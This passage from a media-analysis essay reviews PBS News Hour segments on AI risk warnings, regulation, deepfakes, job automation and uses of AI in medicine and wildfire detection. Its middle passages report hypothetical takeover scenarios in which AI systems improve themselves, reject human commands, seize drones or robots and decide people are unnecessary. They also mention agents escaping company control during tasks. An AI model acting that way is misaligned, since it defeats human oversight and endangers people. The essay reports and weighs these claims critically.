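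While Hinton had worried about machines that outwit people, Marcus described machines that do damage without understanding their instructions, under companies that do not watch them closely enough. He therefore wanted more immediate measures. These were compulsory standards for containing and monitoring agents, which regulators would update over time as they do in finance, and criminal liability for companies that ignore the standards and cause harm. Brangham did not ask who would write the standards or how much they would cost. Nobody from OpenAI took part, so viewers did not hear the company's answer to the charge of arrogance.

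PBS News Hour (2026) opened its 9 September episode with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In a post viewed more than 70 million times, Coxon had written that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they were more frightened in private than in the press. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also reported his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI were too focused on beating each other.

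Ramkumar, who had interviewed Coxon, told Bennett that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, but concluded within months that no private company could develop the technology safely, given the competition and the race with China. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2024, but Coxon had worked at two of the companies. Ramkumar added that a senior Anthropic scientist had publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

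When Bennett asked how this could happen, Ramkumar explained recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains itself or its successors and quickly becomes much more powerful. In some scenarios, such systems learn to reject human commands, gain control of drones or robots, and decide that they don't need people to fulfil their objectives. He stressed that researchers don't necessarily consider this likely.

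This interview presented the views of opponents of regulation only at second hand. Bennett raised the suspicion that companies warn about AI to shape the rules in their own favour. Ramkumar attributed this view to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who calls the practice regulatory capture and says that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to promote its models and raise money. Ramkumar answered that Coxon had left the industry and had nothing obvious to gain. That is a fair defence of Coxon, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's motives.

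Bennett also said that aggressive rules could stifle innovation and competition, and mentioned the concern about China, but both men called the risks "undeniable". The hacking incidents are strong evidence that companies can lose control of agents during a task, but much weaker evidence for a 10 percent chance of extinction, which depends on what far more capable systems would do.

Three days later PBS News carried an AP story about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted the leading companies to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI follow human intentions. On 13 September AP reported that Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. He did not want to give up America's lead over China, and he blamed the warnings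 on unnamed "negative forces".

Nawaz covered the dispute the next evening in PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). She interviewed Witt, a journalist, rather than Amodei or a member of the administration. The two positions differ mainly over whether a slowdown can include China. If only American companies slow down, the United States might lose its lead without making the world much safer. Trump's objection would be much weaker if Chinese companies slowed down too, which is why Coxon and his allies wanted an agreement between the two countries. Ramkumar had called that "a long shot".

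A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking competition law by coordinating a slowdown, according to an AP story that PBS News listed on 19 September. The plaintiffs argued that customers would get less for their paid subscriptions.

Senator Warner appeared as a guest on 15 September and argued that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing to China. Two days later, Bennett interviewed Coxon in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), after OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Coxon had just over ten minutes, three more than Ramkumar was given to explain his views.

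Trump continued to reject the warnings. In PBS News' *Trump dismisses concerns about AI risks at UN* (2026), he said he was replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because it was more accurate. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that a week later he met technology executives in Washington, many of whom had called for a slowdown, and announced their promise to supervise themselves.

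That evening Bennett interviewed Marcus for PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). The introduction included Trump's argument that AI was transforming the economy and that the country must not fall behind China. Marcus objected to relying on a voluntary promise, which leaves companies to judge their own precautions. This was consistent with his August interview, in which he had said that OpenAI neglected basic precautions and that companies should face criminal liability.

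Whether companies would restrain themselves came up again on 19 November, when Brangham discussed Anthropic's share offering with Jessica Lessin. On 27 November Bennett interviewed Ayanna Howard, the president of Spelman College, who began her technical career at NASA. The interview, PBS News' *Exploring an AI reboot and the ethics that surround it* (2026), was about her book on the ethics of using AI in drones, robots and other machines.

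## Reports on deepfakes, jobs and everyday uses of AI

For many years, News Hour has repeatedly covered the benefits of AI and the worries that Hinton did not want to displace, such as fake news and unemployment. Some segments aired far enough apart to compare early forecasts with later events.

### Deepfakes

On 12 June 2019, the night before a congressional hearing on deepfakes, the programme broadcast O'Brien's *Why deepfake videos are becoming more difficult to detect*. In the report, the computer scientist Hao Li put a moving model of O'Brien's face on his own head. O'Brien then tried on the faces of Justin Trudeau and Justin Bieber. Li intended the technology for entertainment, but he expected that people would eventually be unable to tell such videos from real ones.

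Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, explained how computers learned to make the fakes. Programmers set two AI programs against each other in what is called a generative adversarial network. One program produces a fake image and the other judges whether it looks fake. If it does, the first program changes the image and tries again, and the two quickly repeat this a few billion times. Farid said this had "democratized access", because computers do work that once took a skilled person. The method also makes detection harder, since a forger can use a good test for fakes as the judge and train a program to pass it.

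Farid was most worried about the 2020 election. His team was studying hundreds of hours of video of each major candidate to learn how that person's speech and gestures go together, so that software could estimate whether a new video was consistent with the old ones. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was supporting about 70 other techniques. Its project manager, Matt Turek, showed software that compared lip movements with sound, and software that checked whether the light on two faces came from the same direction. A third program detected a jump in the motion of a security video from which someone had removed a car. Turek reasoned that each extra check gives the forger one more thing to get right.

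Nobody has shown that a deepfake affected the result of the 2020 election. A month before O'Brien's report, a doctored video that made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi seem drunk went viral. It was much cruder than a deepfake, and Facebook refused to delete it. Better detection would not have changed that decision. Farid complained that the platforms tolerated such material because it attracted viewers.

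By the next presidential election, making a fake took much less effort. PBS News Hour's *How AI is being used to create ‘deepfakes’ online*, from April 2023, discussed images including a fake picture of Donald Trump in a prisoner's jumpsuit. In Brangham and Cuevas's *The potentially dangerous implications of an AI tool creating extremely realistic video*, from 21 February 2024, Brangham showed viewers clips of a puppy on an Italian window sill and a woman walking through Tokyo that OpenAI's program Sora had generated from a sentence or two of text. His guest Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia.org was building tools to detect political fakes, said the clips had left him "absolutely terrified".

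Farid imagined a video of a candidate being rushed to hospital, followed by fake doctors giving a poor prognosis, just before the vote. He also cited two real cases. Voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls that imitated President Biden, and a man had given away $25 million after a video call with people he took for his colleagues. These cases were stronger evidence of harm than the demonstrations Farid had mainly relied on in 2019. But the calls were only audio and the other case was a fraud, so the fake candidate video was still a prediction.

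Brangham and Cuevas spent much of the interview on remedies. Etzioni explained that watermarks, which mark a video as AI-made, don't stop forgers who use programs without them. He said forgers can also get around detection tools, including his own. Several states had banned deepfakes in the weeks before an election, but those laws would not stop foreign governments.

Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided the 2024 election, but Etzioni's more general forecast, that things would get worse before they got better, has held up well. In *AI content spreads confusion and misinformation, critics say* (2025), Brangham reported on "AI slop", mass-produced AI content that had become almost unavoidable on social media.

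The clearest harm to individuals came from putting celebrities' faces into pornography, which O'Brien had mentioned only briefly in 2019. In February 2024, Yang covered fake sexual images of Taylor Swift in *Pressure grows on Congress to curb deepfake pornography*. Six months later, Sy discussed Google's attempts to keep such material out of its search results in *Sexual images posted online worsened by AI and deepfakes*. By 1 June 2026, when Brangham and Lane's *Authorities struggle to stop AI tools generating nude images without consent* aired, the victims included high school students.

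Kolina Koltai of the investigative news site Bellingcat told Brangham about three methods. Some tools remove the clothes from a real photograph and generate a body. Others create a new image from only a face, perhaps taken from Facebook. A third kind puts the face on a performer in an existing pornographic video. Koltai said that anyone with "a dollar and five minutes" could make a convincing picture. She also said people had repeatedly used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images of adults and minors.

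The detection methods of 2019 do little to help these victims. Farid's approach needed hundreds of hours of video, which exist for a presidential candidate but not for a teenager. A picture can also humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

Koltai therefore focused on the law and on money. Under the federal Take It Down Act, platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a complaint, and she believed the authorities had charged three people so far. She also said the Act made it a crime to create such images, but PBS News had described it in 2025 as a measure against posting them. The difference matters if someone makes an image but never posts it. Minnesota had gone further with a ban on the tools themselves, due to take effect in August 2026. Koltai compared closing individual websites to a game of Whac-A-Mole and thought their owners would move on to something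 else only if they could no longer make money.

### Jobs

On 20 May 2015, Ifill introduced Sreenivasan's report for PBS News Hour by saying, "Have you ever worried you might lose your job to a robot? I have." Two years later, Solman asked a broader question in PBS News Hour's *Is a fully automated, job-free future just around the corner?* (2017). His interviewees included Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, according to Oxford Martin School's *Are we on the brink of a jobless future?* (2017). Bennett interviewed Josh Tyrangiel for PBS News in April 2026.

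| Segment | Work thought to be at risk | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Sreenivasan, May 2015 | Paralegals, lawyers, pharmacists, pathologists, radiologists, office workers, truck drivers | A prototype truck, existing software and experts' predictions |
| Solman, August 2017 | Human work in general | Interviews with technology thinkers, computer scientists and the two Oxford researchers |
| Bennett, April 2026 | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Tyrangiel's conversations with economists and chief executives |

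The author Martin Ford told Sreenivasan that automation might affect many of the best jobs, because software can take over desk work. Daphne Koller, an AI scientist and the president of the online teaching company Coursera, said existing programs could already do 80 to 90 percent of a paralegal's job. She thought AI would quite likely do to paralegals what the tractor did to farmers.

If Koller's figure was right, one paralegal could do the work of five or ten. That would eliminate most paralegal jobs only if the amount of legal work stayed about the same. Stuart Russell gave PBS News Hour an example of how the amount of work might grow instead. Many cities leave graffiti on walls because removing it costs too much, but a person with a team of robots could clean ten times as much, which would make the job worth paying for. The effect on employment depends on how much demand for a service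 rises when its price falls, which neither guest estimated.

Frey and Osborne are known for estimating that 47 percent of American jobs might be vulnerable to automation, a figure Radio Open Source has also cited. Those jobs would not necessarily be lost, because employers also have to find the machines affordable and reliable, and may give workers other tasks.

Jerry Kaplan, the sceptic in Solman's 2024 report on human extinction, was much more worried about job losses. In July 2015 he told Solman that automation could lead to a humanitarian crisis and that jobs from golf caddie to bank teller were at risk, according to PBS News Hour's summary.

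The job-free future has not arrived. Bennett described the employment data in April 2026 as "deeply contested", and Tyrangiel said that even the most worried economists did not claim to see the effect in the data yet. He spoke of unemployment at 10 or 15 percent as something to plan for. Most of the 2015 guests gave no dates, so they could still be right. The only prediction with a deadline in Sreenivasan's report came from Tuomas Sandholm, who built the poker program Claudico. He expected it to beat its human opponents within one to five years, and its successor, Libratus, did so in less than two.

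Truck driving shows that a working demonstration may not soon change employment. Sreenivasan's report included a Daimler truck already driving itself on test runs across Nevada, and suggested that drivers would become more like pilots who oversee a computer. Solman returned to the subject in PBS News Hour's *Are driverless vehicles the end of the road for truckers?* (2018). At the time, the sociologist Steve Viscelli said the biggest near-term threat was to the quality of drivers' jobs, not their number, Penn Today reported. New England Public Media's *Is the future of trucking self-driving big rigs?* (2025) still treated the removal of human drivers as an open question.

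Ford's focus on office work looks more justified now than it did then. In PBS News Hour's *How future workers will adapt as AI reshapes jobs*, from September 2025, Bennett and former labor secretary Robert Reich discussed companies that use AI instead of hiring. This could hurt young people even without layoffs, because these companies leave junior posts unfilled.

Tyrangiel told PBS News that economists disagreed largely by generation. Many older economists expected workers to adjust, as they had after earlier inventions, if the change took a decade or more. Younger economists accepted this history but thought AI would spread much faster. Electrification took about 40 years because people had to build the network, whereas software needs far less construction. The younger economists feared that by the time job losses appeared in the statistics, it would be too late to prepare.

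Both groups can accept the same employment figures, so the lack of a visible effect does not settle their dispute. It would help to know how quickly companies are handing work over to AI. The chief executives of some of the largest American companies told Tyrangiel that investors wanted to see returns on AI in 2026, and that without those returns they would cut staff and replace labour with automation. This is useful evidence of what they intended, but most would not speak on the record. They also said they might not attribute the cuts to AI, so a company's public explanation for its layoffs is a poor measure of the technology's effect.

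Tyrangiel said these executives wanted Washington to regulate AI and make contingency plans, because a company that kept its workers could lose investors to a competitor that cut them. He found little interest among mainstream lawmakers. He advised viewers to learn which tasks they could trust the software with. This may protect an individual, but it would not help the workforce as a whole if companies need fewer people. In June 2026 Nawaz reported that a non-profit called RAISE US was bringing together states, large employers and AI companies to prepare workers for displacement.

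### Medicine, wildfires, video and robots

Sreenivasan's report for PBS News Hour on 12 May 2015 covered Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show Jeopardy. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center were training it to combine a patient's details with current medical research. Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist, asked it about a 55-year-old man whose cancer had spread to nearby lymph glands. Watson listed the recommended treatments, then suggested a combination of two chemotherapy drugs. A button led to the studies behind the choice.

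Sreenivasan said the team was teaching Watson to diagnose cancer, but this patient had already been diagnosed and had surgery. Viewers saw the system recommend a treatment but did not learn how often its recommendations were right or whether patients did better when doctors used it.

The report did explain the limits well. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, expected computers to do well with simple complaints and with very complex cases, such as a rare cancer with known mutations. They struggled with the messy cases in between, where a computer might suggest bubonic plague for a patient who probably had flu. Wachter also described a teenager at his own hospital who barely survived 39 times the correct dose of an antibiotic. The computer had issued warnings, but they looked exactly like those for a 1 percent overdose, and the staff, who received thousands of alerts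 a day, dismissed them.

O'Brien and Hellerman's *How AI is helping researchers develop antibiotics to fight drug-resistant infections*, which aired on 27 May 2026, also covered antibiotics. Researchers used to test stored chemicals on bacteria one by one, and less than 1 percent looked promising. Jim Collins and his team in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trained a neural network to connect a molecule's structure with its ability to kill bacteria. They then searched a library of 6,000 compounds for one that was effective, harmless to human cells and not already known as an antibiotic. Only one, which they named halicin, met all three.

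The team then designed new molecules. To find a drug for gonorrhoea, the system screened 45 million chemical fragments and used the most promising one to generate another seven million candidates. After further filtering, the researchers made two and tested them in the laboratory. One killed drug-resistant gonorrhoea without serious harm to human cells, and the other was less successful.

O'Brien and Hellerman said that AI does not speed up clinical trials or make antibiotics profitable enough to interest large drug companies. Collins said that AI had "changed the game" in the race against resistance. The report supports that claim for the search stage, but killing bacteria in a dish is only an early step towards curing a patient.

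O'Brien was less cautious in PBS News Hour's *Scientists harness power of AI to battle wildfires* (2024). MyRadar, a small weather company in Florida, planned to launch 150 to 200 or more satellites, each about the size of a Rubik's Cube. Existing satellites either took images with too little detail or passed over a place too rarely. The new ones would return in less than an hour and process their own images, so they could send a short alert instead of all the data.

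O'Brien used the example of a dog to explain the image recognition. The network examines small parts of a picture for edges, shapes and textures, then combines them over larger and larger areas until it can guess what the picture shows. During training, it compares its guesses with the pictures' labels and adjusts when they are wrong. MyRadar would do the same with images of fire and smoke. The company hoped to launch its first satellite that October. The report did not include an estimate of how many false alarms to expect.

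In August 2026, Tracy (2026) reported in *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* on more than 1,400 cameras that the company Pano AI had installed in 17 states. Its software sorts images into smoke or no smoke, and a human analyst checks each warning before alerting firefighters. California has its own network of more than 1,200 cameras. Phillip SeLegue of the state fire agency said these cameras had spotted fires before the first emergency call about half the time, once by 20 minutes.

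That is better evidence than a launch plan, although Tracy gave no figures for false alarms or missed fires. He also showed the launch of the first three satellites for FireSat, a separate project that aims to detect a new fire anywhere on Earth within 20 minutes, using a planned fleet of 50.

The second half of O'Brien's 2024 report covered a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix and test materials for better batteries. Software searches millions of scientific papers and predicts which compounds are worth trying. Gerbrand Ceder, the scientist in charge, said work that used to take months now took days. He also said a new material typically takes 18 to 20 years to reach the market, and faster experiments shorten only part of that time.

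PBS News Hour's *AI startup touts new possibilities for video creators, but concerns remain* (2026) presented AI video, which had terrified Etzioni in 2024, as a creative tool. Mike Cerre reported on a company founded by one of YouTube's creators. The introduction suggested that the company could change video storytelling as dramatically as YouTube had changed distribution. This is a large claim for a start-up, and cheaper production would not resolve illustrators' 2023 objection to companies using their work without permission.

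The programme has usually discussed the ethics of robots with writers of new books. Brown interviewed John Markoff in *Why humanity is essential to the future of A.I* (November 2015), and Sreenivasan interviewed the science journalist David Ewing Duncan in *What will a future with robots look like?* (July 2019). Duncan's segment raised the possibility of programming morality into machines.

In November 2026, Bennett interviewed Ayanna Howard, who has built robots and run engineering schools, for PBS News. Her book, Rebooting the Machines, is about how AI can benefit everyone and not "just a select few", according to her website. She holds the people who design AI systems responsible for making them ethical, inclusive and accountable.

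### Filmed reports and studio interviews

Filmed reports let viewers see some of these systems work. In O'Brien's antibiotics report, they could compare the successful compound with the weaker one by the colours on a laboratory plate. But a demonstration shows that a system can work, not how often it fails, and the person who chooses the example often has an interest in the result. Turek's examples from DARPA were all fakes the software had caught. MyRadar's own executives explained the advantages of satellites they had not yet launched.

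Studio interviews depend more on the guest's word. Koltai's "dollar and five minutes" estimate came from her own investigations, and the programme could hardly have tested it on air. Tyrangiel relayed what unnamed executives had told him, so viewers could not judge whether those executives were candid. Brangham's interview with Etzioni was a partial exception because it included the Sora clips. Viewers could see how realistic the clips were, although OpenAI had selected them.

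An interviewer, however, can raise an objection and get an immediate answer. When Brangham suggested that detection would always lag behind new fakes, Etzioni agreed that the problem would get worse. Kris and Wachter appeared separately in the Watson report, and neither had to respond to the other.

Film of a truck steering itself through Nevada showed what the truck could do, and an executive's plan to cut staff showed what the executive intended, but neither format could show job losses that had not happened yet. To test the forecasts, viewers would have needed to know how many people worked in the threatened occupations and how that number was changing. Neither Sreenivasan in 2015 nor Bennett in 2026 gave them those figures.
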